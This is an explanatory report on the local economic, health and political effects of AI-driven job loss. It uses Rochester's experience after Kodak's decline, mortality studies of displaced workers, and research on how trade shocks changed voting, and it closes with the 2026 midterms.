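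Richard Florida argues that cities will matter more because of the kind of work AI leaves to people. He divides work into manual, cognitive and social, and thinks AI is automating the first two while making social skills more valuable. People with those skills cluster in big cities. He also says that AI companies are based in San Francisco and that businesses in New York apply their products.

New York shows how a city can both gain and lose from AI. CRE Daily's *New York AI Warning Raises Stakes for Office Market* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are driving demand for offices in Manhattan, while AI puts pressure on the industries that fill most of the other offices. The city's comptroller, Mark Levine, and his economists put the odds of AI helping or hurting the local economy at about 50/50, according to City & State's *Levine* (2026). Levine also said that Wall Street has done well partly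 by financing the AI boom. New York could therefore lose office jobs if AI succeeds and finance jobs if investors lose faith in it.

Even where AI companies grow, a displaced claims adjuster is unlikely to get a job at one. That person would benefit mostly through the local multiplier, the jobs that the companies' growth creates in other local businesses. Rochester had the same mismatch between displaced workers and new jobs when its hospitals expanded.

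The opposite view is that AI will spread work out. Goff, who reviews research on city size, argues that cities make people productive largely by letting them learn from one another, and that AI can now supply much of that knowledge anywhere. In a study of about 5,000 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, but did almost nothing for experienced staff. The assistant seemed to pass on what the best agents knew, as a good colleague would. Goff expects research to be an exception, because a study of 20 million articles and 4 million patent applications found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs.

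The resulting forecast is modest. Output per person tends to rise with a city's population raised to a power between 0.05 and 0.10, and Goff predicts that this power will fall by at least 0.01 by 2035. If it fell from 0.07 to 0.06, a city of eight million would produce about 13% more per person than a city of one million, down from about 16%.

High-skill company towns would probably gain little if Florida is right, because they are too small to attract the new firms. They might gain something if Goff is right, because their engineers have always had few other local firms to learn from and so have less to lose when knowledge becomes available everywhere.

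### Losses that are national, and fast

The Federal Reserve could not cut interest rates for Rochester alone, but it could cut them if AI caused job losses across the country. Lower rates raise overall spending, though, and do not restore demand for a particular skill. A firm that can borrow cheaply may buy more AI instead of rehiring the accountants it has just laid off. The jobs that lower rates create may also be in building or retail, which would help the city's total employment more than its professionals. In the Great Recession, the Federal Reserve had cut its main rate almost to zero by the end of 2008, yet national unemployment did not return to its pre-recession level of 5% until late 2015. Yagan found that the places hit hardest still had lower employment that year.

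The worst case is job losses that are both broad and fast. EIG's broad definition counts 27% of US workers as exposed to AI. If a fifth of them lost their jobs within two years and none found other work, unemployment would rise from a little over 4% to nearly 10%, about the peak of the Great Recession.

EIG replies that this is unlikely because AI on that scale needs a lot of computing hardware. Data centres take time to build and already face political opposition, and prices for information processing equipment have been rising at their fastest rate since 1959. EIG adds that such large job losses would come with rapid economic growth, which would raise demand for other kinds of workers, and that a bigger shock would give the Federal Reserve more scope to respond.

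The hardware limit is a good reason to doubt that the whole country would lose jobs overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that the most exposed cities would. If computing power is scarce, employers will use it first to replace the best-paid work, where it saves the most money. San Jose and New York could then lose jobs quickly while the national figures barely moved, and the Federal Reserve would have little reason to act. Growth would help these cities only if some of the extra income were spent there, and much of it may go to the owners of AI companies elsewhere. EIG accepts that in the extreme case, comparisons with the China shock or any other historical event would be pointless, and this would apply to Rochester too.

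### Today's closest matches to Rochester

The places most exposed to AI are mostly big cities with thousands of employers, so they are poor matches for Rochester in 1982. A smaller metro area with one or two dominant white-collar employers would be a closer match. The examples below are meant to illustrate such places and not as forecasts.

Bloomington-Normal, in central Illinois, is the closest match. The insurer State Farm has more than 13,000 employees there, according to the City of Bloomington's *Major Employers*, and another insurer, COUNTRY Financial, has 3,000. The surrounding county has about 171,000 residents. The table uses an assumed 50 to 60 jobs per 100 residents and includes Kodak for comparison.

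| Place | Employer | Local staff | Approximate share of local jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester, 1982 | Kodak | 60,400 | 15% |
| Bloomington-Normal | State Farm | over 13,000 | 13% to 15% |
| Bloomington-Normal | State Farm and COUNTRY Financial | over 16,000 | 16% to 19% |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Epic Systems | 12,800 | about 4% |

State Farm's share of local jobs is about the same as Kodak's was at its peak. If AI let State Farm run its Bloomington offices with half the staff, the city would lose about 6,500 jobs, or 7% of the total. Nothing here suggests the company plans to do this. Spread over ten years, the loss would be 0.7% of local jobs a year, close to Rochester's losses from Kodak's cuts in the mid-1980s, and State Farm could probably manage it without mass layoffs. Over two years, it would be about 3.5% a year, worse than Rochester's worst year in the Great Recession. Each job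 cut might lead to the loss of another 0.3 to 0.7 local jobs, based on the low multipliers that fit Rochester best.

Bloomington-Normal also has an advantage over Rochester in its second-largest employer, the electric vehicle maker Rivian, which has 7,500 local staff. Rivian has risks of its own, but AI is unlikely to threaten its assembly jobs at the same time as State Farm's office jobs.

Madison depends much less on one company. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, is the largest private employer in the county, with 12,800 staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic helped change Madison's reputation as a boomerang city*. It had nearly 4,000 in about 2010, when UW-Madison's *Biz Beat* reported that it had overtaken American Family Insurance. The university and the state government are also large employers, and neither depends on sales of one product. Epic could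 face both kinds of trouble described here, because AI might do much of its programming and might help rivals build competing software cheaply. Demand for software may grow enough to make up for the programming work lost to AI, but not for lost sales if hospitals buy from rivals.

Huntsville relied far more heavily on space and defence spending in 2011 than Rochester ever did on Kodak, though the money went to many contractors. Jobs there depend on what Congress pays for. A federal agency could respond to AI by paying for fewer engineers at its contractors, or by asking the contractors to design more rockets for the same budget.

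Hartford and Des Moines each have several large insurers, so a person laid off by one could normally apply to the others. But if all of them automate claims handling within a few years, their staff would be in much the same position as Nortel's engineers in Ottawa, whose other possible employers were selling into the same collapsing market. AI could therefore make some cities behave like company towns even though no single company dominates them.

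## What does local job loss do to health?

People who lose their jobs are more likely to die in the years that follow, but when a whole area goes into recession, its death rate usually falls. A forecast for a city that loses professional jobs therefore has to estimate the health effects on people who are laid off separately from the effects on their neighbours.

### People who are laid off

The best-known US evidence comes from Pennsylvania during the severe recession of the early 1980s. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched a 5% sample of the state's payroll records to federal death records up to 2006. They studied men who had worked from 1974 to 1979 for the same employer, with at least 50 staff. A man counted as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce a year later was at least 30% below its peak. They compared these men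 with men who had equally steady jobs and had not left in a mass layoff.

In the year after a layoff, men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. The gap shrank with time but was still 10% to 15% after twenty years. If that gap lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men laid off in their sixties lost almost no life expectancy, perhaps because they could soon draw pensions and use Medicare, the public health insurance for people 65 and older.

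Firms might choose to lay off people who are already ill, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect that comparison, and the implied effect of job loss was about the same size.

Lower pay seems to explain much of the long-run gap in mortality. Displaced men earned 15% to 20% less in the long run, and men in the same records who earned 10% less had about 5% higher mortality. The pay cut alone would therefore predict 7.5% to 10% higher mortality, at least half of the long-run effect. But depression or some other factor could cause both the lower pay and the earlier death.

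Denmark's registers link every resident's job to their hospital stays and cause of death. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, compared 33,070 men whose workplace closed between 1986 and 2002 with a much larger group of similar men at stable workplaces. Mortality among the men whose workplace closed was 84% higher in the year of the closure and 10% higher over the following twenty years. Their suicides and suicide attempts rose sharply for three years. They were also more likely to be hospitalised or die because of alcohol-related disease, mental illness or traffic accidents, but not cancer. The effect on mortality was larger where local unemployment was high, so a layoff may do more harm in a company town than in a booming city.

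*Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) studied everyone in Sweden who lost a job when a workplace closed in 1987 or 1988. Men's mortality was 44% higher over the first four years, with no effect after that. Women's overall mortality did not change, but suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in both sexes in the short run. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2018) found that the sudden closure of a Dutch firm raised its older male workers' chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

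Finland was the exception during its deep slump in the early 1990s. *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises* describes a study in which people at closed or heavily downsized workplaces had lower mortality than people at stable ones. The mortality gap between the unemployed and the employed was also smaller during the slump than before it. One likely reason is that poor health causes some of the unemployment in ordinary years, while a deep slump also puts many healthy people out of work. Studies of closures are more convincing than studies of unemployment because a closure dismisses everyone, whatever their health.

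### Places that lose many jobs

Studies of places count deaths among all residents, including those who never worked for the failing employer. *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2020) measures counties' exposure to a change in US trade law. Until 2000, the low tariffs on Chinese goods needed renewal every year and would have risen steeply without it. Congress then made them permanent, which led more firms to buy from China. The industries whose tariffs would have risen most lost the most protection, and a county counted as exposed if many of its people worked in them.

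Pierce and Schott compared deaths in more and less exposed counties from 1990 to 2013. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 2 to 3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people than one at the 25th. The average rate in 2000 was 5. The increase was mainly among white people of working age. They found little effect on suicide or alcohol-related liver disease. An earlier draft stressed suicide and reported fewer fatal heart attacks, so their result for overdoses is firmer than those for other causes.

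A car plant closure is closer to what happens in a company town. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) covers adults aged 18 to 65 in 112 manufacturing counties from 1999 to 2016. In 29 of the counties, an assembly plant closed within the commuting zone, and in the other 83 the plants stayed open. Both groups started with almost the same opioid death rate, about 1 per 100,000. Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid deaths per 100,000 than the others (confidence interval 2.6 to 14.6).

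The largest increase, 20.1 per 100,000, was among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them cannot have worked at the plant, so losing the prospect of a job may do harm, as well as losing a job. In counties with less manufacturing, the estimated effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The study could not rule out the effects of other local changes at the time of the closures.

*Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) compared deaths from all causes in 722 commuting zones before and after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) began to remove tariffs on Mexican goods in 1994. Between 1994 and 2008, age-adjusted mortality rose by 1.9% more in the quarter of areas most exposed to NAFTA than in the least exposed quarter. Among men who were 25 to 44 in 1994, the difference was 8.9%. *The Silk Road of Ashes* (Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, 2026)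 found a 2.1% rise in mortality at ages 25 to 55 in areas with high exposure to NAFTA.

In *Trading Goods for Lives*, people over 65 accounted for about half of the extra deaths, although few of them could have lost a job. Three-quarters of them were women, mostly widows. The study suggests that some had relied on money from children or grandchildren who were now out of work. If so, layoffs can harm the parents and grandparents of the workers who lose their jobs.

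### Why deaths fall in recessions

*Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for the Great Recession. It compared commuting zones that the recession hit hard with those it hit lightly. Each extra percentage point of unemployment between 2007 and 2009 lowered an area's mortality by 0.5%. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies 2.3% fewer deaths a year for at least ten years. The research team surveyed more than 300 experts beforehand, and half expected the recession to raise mortality while only 27% expected it to lower mortality.

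About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people over 65, most of whom were not working. The most likely explanation is that a slump makes a place healthier for everyone, partly through cleaner air. Falling pollution could account for between a fifth and all of the effect. Suicides and road deaths fell too. The method compares places with each other, so it misses any harm the recession did everywhere at once, for example through the stock market crash.

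Both kinds of result can be true, because an area's death rate can fall while the risk rises for those who lost their jobs. Suppose a metro area of a million people has 8,800 deaths a year, and 20,000 people in their forties lose long-held jobs in a recession like that of 2008. About 80 of them (4 in 1,000) would normally die each year. If their death rate rises by 50% to 100% in the first year, that adds 40 to 80 deaths, with perhaps 10 extra deaths a year later on. A fall of 2.3% in deaths across the whole area means about 200 fewer deaths, even after counting the extra deaths among the unemployed.

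This does not explain why trade shocks raise the death rate of a whole area while recessions lower it. *Trading Goods for Lives* argues that the difference depends on which jobs disappear. The table shows how a one-percentage-point fall in the share of people over 15 who have a job affects mortality.

| Source of the job loss | Share of the lost jobs in manufacturing | Change in mortality |
|---|---|---|
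| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Ordinary yearly changes | 33% | −0.35% |
| NAFTA | over 80% | +1.44% |
| Chinese imports | over 90% | +1.54% |

The researchers then tested the idea within the Great Recession alone, since some areas lost mostly factory jobs and others mostly service jobs. Each point of employment lost in manufacturing raised mortality by 1.4%, and each point lost elsewhere lowered it by 1.1%. If *m* is the share of lost jobs that are in manufacturing, the effect of a one-point fall is therefore:

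change in mortality (%) = 1.4 × *m* − 1.1 × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 15%, as in the Great Recession, the formula gives a fall in mortality of about 0.7%, close to the figure in the table. It gives a rise only if manufacturing accounts for more than about 44% of the lost jobs.

It is unclear why factory jobs are different. Factories employ many men aged 25 to 44, but that does not seem to be the reason, because factory job losses raised mortality whether or not the people losing them were young men. Factory jobs may have been worse to lose because they paid unusually well for the skills they required and lasted a long time.

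### Lost jobs or more drugs?

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton grouped deaths from drugs, suicide and alcohol as "deaths of despair" and blamed them largely on the long decline of opportunities for less educated Americans. Others blame the supply of drugs, which began with the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin from 1996 and later included heroin and fentanyl. Ruhm (2019) attributed less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015 to changes in local economies. Alpert and others (2022) found that overdose deaths grew much more slowly in five states whose strict prescription rules had discouraged the maker of OxyContin from marketing it there.

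The car-plant study allows a rough estimate of how much job loss contributed to the rise in opioid deaths. These deaths rose from about 1 to 12 per 100,000 in counties where no plant closed, and by a further 8.6 per 100,000 where one did. So even in counties with a closure, more than half of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Most counties had no such closure, so job loss must explain much less of the national increase. Venkataramani and colleagues warn against using their results to play down the role of drug supply.

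Job loss and the drug supply also interact. In an interview for the AEA's *Numbing the China shock* (2020), Schott said that the overdoses might reflect greater demand for opioids or greater supply. Laid-off workers may have obtained painkillers by qualifying for disability benefits, or sold drugs to make up lost income. But job loss also raised mortality in Pennsylvania in the 1980s and in Denmark, without an opioid epidemic. Job loss probably makes people more vulnerable in most places, while the local drug supply affects how many of them die of an overdose.

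### Rochester's health record

No study appears to isolate the effect of Kodak's layoffs on health. The natural test would compare deaths and overdoses in Monroe County (Rochester) with those in Erie County (Buffalo) and Onondaga County (Syracuse), before and after the deepest cuts. The results would be hard to interpret because the effect on people who lost their jobs is too small to stand out in a county's death rate.

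If Kodak had laid off all 55,000 people whose jobs disappeared, and 10 in 1,000 of them would normally die each year, a 10% to 15% increase in their death rate would add 55 to 83 deaths a year. The assumed normal rate is about what Sullivan and von Wachter found for the men they studied once those men were older. The metro area has roughly 9,000 deaths a year, so the increase would be less than 1%. The real number of added deaths must be lower, because Kodak cut many of the jobs without layoffs, and men displaced close to retirement suffered little lasting harm.

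The effect on the wider community could be larger. The gap of about 14,000 jobs that opened between Rochester and Buffalo equals about 1.6% of Rochester's residents over 15. If all of those were factory jobs, the estimate in *Trading Goods for Lives* would imply about 2% higher mortality, or roughly 200 deaths a year. But mortality differs between places by more than that for other reasons. Even before NAFTA, mortality in the areas most exposed to it was nearly 5% higher than in the least exposed. Poverty in the city of Rochester, much of which Kodak's decline did not cause, would also raise its death rate.

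Kodak's pollution is a separate cause of illness. Its film plants released large amounts of solvents, including methylene chloride, which US regulators consider a likely carcinogen. Former workers and neighbours could develop cancers decades after exposure, at about the time the company was shrinking. Job loss had no effect on cancer in the Danish study, so a cluster of cancers near the plants would suggest that chemicals, rather than layoffs, were the cause. Closing the plants would also have made the air cleaner, which may have saved some lives in the same years.

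Drug supply also makes it harder to judge from overdose rates how much the layoffs harmed health in Rochester. New York was one of the five states with strict prescription rules, so Rochester probably had less OxyContin than the car towns of the Midwest when Kodak made its steepest cuts. The smaller supply could have kept overdoses low in those years even if the layoffs were harmful, and a later rise could be due to the arrival of fentanyl.

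### Would professionals fare the same?

The few studies that separate people by education disagree. According to *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises*, a study of Swedish men found that during the crisis of the early 1990s, unemployment was associated with higher mortality at every level of education, most strongly among the least educated. By 2001, the relative increase was greater among men with more education. *Are some populations resilient to recessions?* reports that in Finland between 1989 and 1996, each extra percentage point of regional unemployment was associated with a 7% rise in mortality among men with higher education, mainly from heart disease and suicide, but with no rise among less educated men or among women.

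The Finnish result is for whole regions, so it doesn't show that the men who died had lost their jobs. The rise is also proportional, and graduates' death rate was low to begin with. If 2 in 1,000 graduates and 6 in 1,000 less educated men die each year, a 50% rise among graduates adds one death per 1,000, while a 20% rise among the less educated adds 1.2. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a degree protects people's health when a slump is deep enough to affect graduates.

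The Pennsylvania study is consistent with this. The effect of job loss on mortality did not differ significantly between manufacturing and other industries, and men who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality. If job loss raises mortality mainly by reducing pay, a long-serving engineer who can find only much lower-paid work is at risk in any industry.

The formula from the Great Recession is not a reliable guide to what happens when a city loses many office jobs. It predicts fewer deaths because the lost jobs are not in manufacturing, but *Lives Versus Livelihoods* found a reduction in deaths only among people with no education beyond high school, so graduates did not benefit. Much of that reduction may also have come from cleaner air, and closing an insurance office removes little pollution other than that from its staff's commuting.

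The formula also classifies jobs by the employer's industry. It would treat Kodak's chemists and accountants mostly as manufacturing workers but State Farm's accountants as service workers, although accountants at both companies do similar work. If factory jobs were special because they paid more than workers could earn elsewhere, the same may be true of well-paid specialist jobs in a high-skill company town. Displaced professionals would then resemble factory workers more than the formula implies.

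Savings should help, since a household that can pay its mortgage for a year has less to fear from a layoff. But savings cannot replace status, colleagues or a daily routine, and the Danish researchers suggest that losing these also harms health. The Nordic increases in suicide and alcohol-related deaths occurred despite generous benefits, which suggests that lost income is not the only cause.

Losing health insurance is a particular worry in the United States, where most professionals get it through their employer. Federal law lets most laid-off workers stay on the employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they have to pay the full premium. If a family plan costs $24,000 a year and the employer paid three-quarters, the family's bill rises from $6,000 to $24,000 just as the salary stops. Since 2014, insurers have had to accept people who are already ill, so losing employer coverage is less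 dangerous than it was when Kodak made most of its cuts. Retirees can lose coverage too. Kodak stopped paying for its retirees' health care during its bankruptcy.

Losing insurance does not seem to be the main reason that job loss shortens lives. Job loss also raised mortality in Denmark and Sweden, where everyone has public health care. NAFTA raised mortality without changing the share of Americans with insurance, although more people aged 45 to 64 enrolled in Medicare, presumably because they qualified for disability benefits. These results are averages, however, and Sullivan and von Wachter had no data on insurance. For someone halfway through cancer treatment, a gap in insurance could matter more than the lost salary.

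So far, AI seems to have affected the most exposed occupations through a freeze on hiring beginners, which none of these studies covers. The nearest evidence is the rise in opioid deaths among young white men after car plants closed, but those men lived in factory counties and usually had no degree. No one yet knows how being shut out of a profession affects young graduates' health.

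## How does local job loss change politics?

The rise in Chinese imports that eliminated jobs in many factory towns also changed how those towns voted. The effect on presidential elections was small, about one percentage point, but recent elections have been close enough for that to matter. There is much less evidence about professionals, and the idea that laid-off office workers will lead the next political revolt is still a prediction.

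### Votes in places hit by Chinese imports

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared US elections between 2000 and 2016 in places with more and less import competition. As in their work on earnings, they counted only the import growth that came from China's growing capacity to export. They divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of one county that lies in one congressional district, because districts often cut across commuting zones. They assigned each piece the exposure of its commuting zone and weighted it by its share of the district's voting-age population.

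The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Each figure is the extra change in the more exposed place.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters in House elections | 2002–10 | +2.6 points |
| Donations from the most left-wing third of donors | 2002–10 | +35% |
| Donations from the most right-wing third of donors | 2002–10 | +23% |
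| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–12 | +5 points |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–10 | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–10 | +11.8 points |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–16 | +13.2 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–16 | +1.0 point |

In districts exposed to Chinese imports, Republicans won more House seats without winning more votes overall. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points can decide the seat, and lost them in districts that were safe for one party, though the estimates for each type are imprecise. China's export boom was almost over by 2008, but exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans until 2010, when the conservative Tea Party movement brought many new candidates into Congress. Local job loss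 may therefore have little effect on elections until a movement or a candidate makes use of it.

The direction of the shift depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white. In other counties, the chance of electing a liberal Democrat rose by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016, while the chance of electing a moderate Democrat fell by 21.1. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of county. Republicans gained seats overall because there are far more majority-white counties.

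Autor and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot tell how much each contributes. Job loss cuts local tax revenue and puts more people on benefits, so groups may compete harder for public money and turn to politicians they see as their champions. Economic trouble may also make people identify more strongly with their ethnic group or nation, and politicians can then win by stirring up those divisions.

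The presidential result is easier to interpret, because every county chooses between the same candidates. Exposed counties moved towards the Republican in 2008, when a Republican was leaving the White House, and again in 2016, when a Democrat was, so they were not simply punishing the party in power. A separate calculation by the same economists found that if the import shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency in 2016. It assumes that imports affected the election only by changing local vote shares.

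### How firm the trade evidence is

The estimates are less precise than they look in the table. Given the margins of error, the 11.8-point estimate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 23 points, and the presidential estimate anywhere from zero to about 2. Autor and his co-authors call their evidence "strong though not definitive" and warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of a false result.

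By contrast, Che and others (2016) found that Democrats gained House votes in counties more exposed to Chinese imports, and that Republican presidential candidates did worse there. The House result is compatible with the table, where the Republican share of the House vote also fell slightly, but the presidential result contradicts it. Autor and colleagues reply that Che's presidential estimate covers an earlier period, 1992 to 2008, and comes from a single regression with so many controls that it is hard to interpret. Their defence is fair, but it also means that the estimated effect on presidential votes depends on the years and controls researchers choose.

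Feigenbaum and Hall (2015) found that members of Congress from exposed districts voted for more protectionist bills, but that through 2008 incumbents there were no more likely to lose. This fits with a shift in seats that began in 2010. It also suggests that politicians can respond to job loss by changing their policies before voters replace them.

Layoffs are a more direct measure of job loss than imports. The political scientists Leonardo Baccini and Stephen Weymouth reported in 2021 that where manufacturing layoffs were high, white voters were more likely to vote for Republican challengers and Black voters were more likely to vote for Democrats. This matches the split in the trade study.

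Most of this evidence is about places, so it can't show that the people who lost jobs changed their votes. Turnout rose in the exposed districts, so some of the shift may have come from people who had not voted before. The electorate also changed, because many of the young people and newcomers who filled the later jobs could vote by 2016.

Research on automation has found political effects similar to those of trade. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which the spread of industrial robots raised support for the far right and for economic nationalism. But the workers in those studies tended to blame trade and immigration for their insecurity, not the robots. If people who lose work to AI also blame something else, a party could benefit from their anger without having any policy on AI.

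### How Rochester voted

Monroe County, which includes Rochester, is mostly white and lost tens of thousands of factory jobs, yet it moved to the left. The pattern in the trade studies would have predicted a move to the right.

Monroe County was well to the right of New York State in 2000 and slightly to its left in 2024, and most of that change came during the years of Kodak's deepest cuts. Jimmy Carter carried the county in 1980, although Ronald Reagan won the state. Reagan won both in 1984. In 1988 the county split almost evenly while the state voted Democratic, and Democrats have won the county in every presidential election since. Their lead there was about 6 points in 2000, compared with 25 in the state. Since 2008 it has been roughly 15 to 21 points, while their lead in the state fell to about 13 by 2024.

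The Democratic lead in Buffalo's Erie County fell from about 19 points in 2000 to about 7 in 2016, while Monroe County's rose from 6 to 15. The five counties that border Monroe, all more rural, voted for Donald Trump in 2016.

Monroe's shift fits a national trend. *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how white voters without degrees went from an even split around 2000 to two-to-one support for Republicans by 2016, while white graduates moved from the Republicans to the Democrats. A county with many graduates would have moved left with or without Kodak. But Buffalo's metro area has nearly as large a share of graduates as Rochester's, so education can't explain the whole gap between them. Buffalo probably also started with more white union members who voted Democratic in 2000 and could later leave the party, and Rochester with more moderate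 suburban Republicans.

The effect of Kodak's decline on the vote would be hard to see even if it followed the trade pattern. A one-point rise in the Republican share of the vote narrows the Democratic lead by two points, and Monroe County's lead changed by about nine points between 2000 and 2016 for all reasons combined. The county's record does show that a city can lose its main employer without turning to the right. It doesn't show how Kodak's engineers voted, and those who left for Boston or California voted there.

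### The prediction of a professional revolt

According to Angelo's *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (2026), Chakravorti expects laid-off professionals to become a stronger political force than factory workers were. He argues that they are on LinkedIn, know how to reach their member of Congress, and are good at writing, web design, data analysis and marketing. Many live in the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit, in states that decide presidential elections. He thinks the threat of job loss could be enough to move them, and that either party could win them with a convincing plan.

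His own essay, *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself* (Chakravorti, 2026), adds that these voters will know exactly whom to blame. It reports that states where many jobs are at risk are already legislating on AI four times as actively as states where fewer are. That may be weak evidence about displacement, since states such as California and New York pass a lot of technology law anyway.

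Turnout is another reason to take the prediction seriously. Graduates are more likely to vote than other people, especially in midterm elections, when the president is not on the ballot. Jacobin's *The Democratic Coalition Still Has a Class Problem* (2026) describes the 2026 electorate as tilted towards graduates.

A shift in votes no larger than the one that followed Chinese imports could decide a close state, if all the voters who switched moved in the same direction. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 29,000 votes out of roughly 3.4 million. If one voter in a hundred had switched from him to his opponent, the margin would have moved by about 68,000 votes, enough to lose him the state.

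Geography gives Chakravorti's argument less support. He estimates that one-sixth of the jobs at risk are in swing states, but the seven states usually called swing states have about 18% of the US population, so they are no more exposed than the rest of the country. Their suburbs matter politically because elections there are close, and any other grievance would matter just as much.

Professionals' networks and skills may also make a political revolt less likely. Those who are best at organising a campaign tend to find another job soonest, often in another city. The workers least able to recover from losing a job to AI are mostly clerks and receptionists, who have fewer such connections. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade changed politics partly because its damage was concentrated in certain places and groups. So far AI has mainly reduced hiring, which is less visible than a plant closure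 because it leaves no closed building or list of dismissed staff.

The trade evidence does not show whether displaced professionals would move left or right. If the response depends on race, mostly white suburbs should move right. If people move toward the political side that already dominates where they live, exposed cities should move further left. Chakravorti's argument is based on what professionals are able to do and lacks evidence of how they have voted after losing their jobs.

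### How places exposed to AI vote

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Mark Muro, Todd Jones and Shriya Methkupally, Brookings, June 2026) found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, although Democrats won well under a fifth of all counties. Those 62 counties have 75% of the population of the 100. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, the exposure measure uses records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and gives tasks that AI completes by itself twice the weight of tasks it helps with. On this measure, between 14% and 19% of workers in Manhattan are exposed.

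Brookings attributes the pattern to office work clustering in cities, which vote Democratic. Earlier automation showed the opposite pattern. Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* found that nine of the ten states most exposed to it voted for Trump in 2016. The economist Jonathan Hersh, interviewed in KAZU's *Research finds how AI will impact demographics differently* (2025), also found that the people whose jobs AI changes first are typically white-collar and urban, and often Democratic, but he stressed that AI was changing their work, not eliminating it.

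These facts show how exposed places already vote, not how AI has changed their votes. The Brookings researchers acknowledge this but expect the bluest counties to become "hotbeds of some of the AI era's most agitated voters". Most of those counties are so safely Democratic that further anger would not change which party wins, but it could change which Democrat does. Lichtenberg connects the analysis to New York's primaries that month, in which candidates backed by Zohran Mamdani, the city's democratic socialist mayor, beat Democratic incumbents in several congressional districts. The result resembles the losses of moderate Democrats in the trade study, but the link to AI is the journalist's guess. New Yorkers had many other reasons to vote as they did, including rent.

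A few of the places exposed to AI are politically competitive. Bove (2026) notes in *AI is primarily a blue state problem* that Arizona and Georgia, both of which Trump won in 2024, are also highly exposed.

The closest thing to a measurement of AI's effect on votes concerns job growth, not job loss. Antoniades and colleagues used millions of job advertisements to estimate how far AI vacancies tightened each county's labour market after ChatGPT's release, then compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential votes. A typical increase, about a tenth of a percentage point in AI's share, was associated with a Democratic vote 3.4 points higher. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds. They attribute the gains to moderates rewarding the party in power for a good local economy and to new jobs attracting graduates, who lean Democratic.

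The estimate looks too large. It implies that a very small change in job advertisements had more than three times the effect of Chinese imports on presidential votes. Counties with AI vacancies also have many graduates, who moved away from the Democrats less than other voters did in 2024. A test on the 2016 and 2020 elections, before most firms had adopted AI, helps rule out some other explanations, but not a difference between voters that widened only in 2024. If the first reason is right, though, the same moderates would punish whichever party is in power when AI starts to cut jobs.

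### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres helped shape key races, and that political groups funded by the AI industry struggled to win races despite their spending. Yet in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the smallest share for any issue (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

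The polls differ partly because they asked different questions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. A voter can name several major factors but only one top issue, so both results can be true. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that a survey before the election had also put living costs well ahead of AI. But in another poll, 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community.

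Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but these results are weak evidence of how job loss affects politics. People objected to electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment, and some in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where nobody works. Much of the construction is in rural areas, while the workers most exposed to AI live in big cities. Opposition also crossed party lines. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll did not want a data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

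Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In a March NBC News poll, 20% of Americans thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats, Bove reports. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 65% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans.

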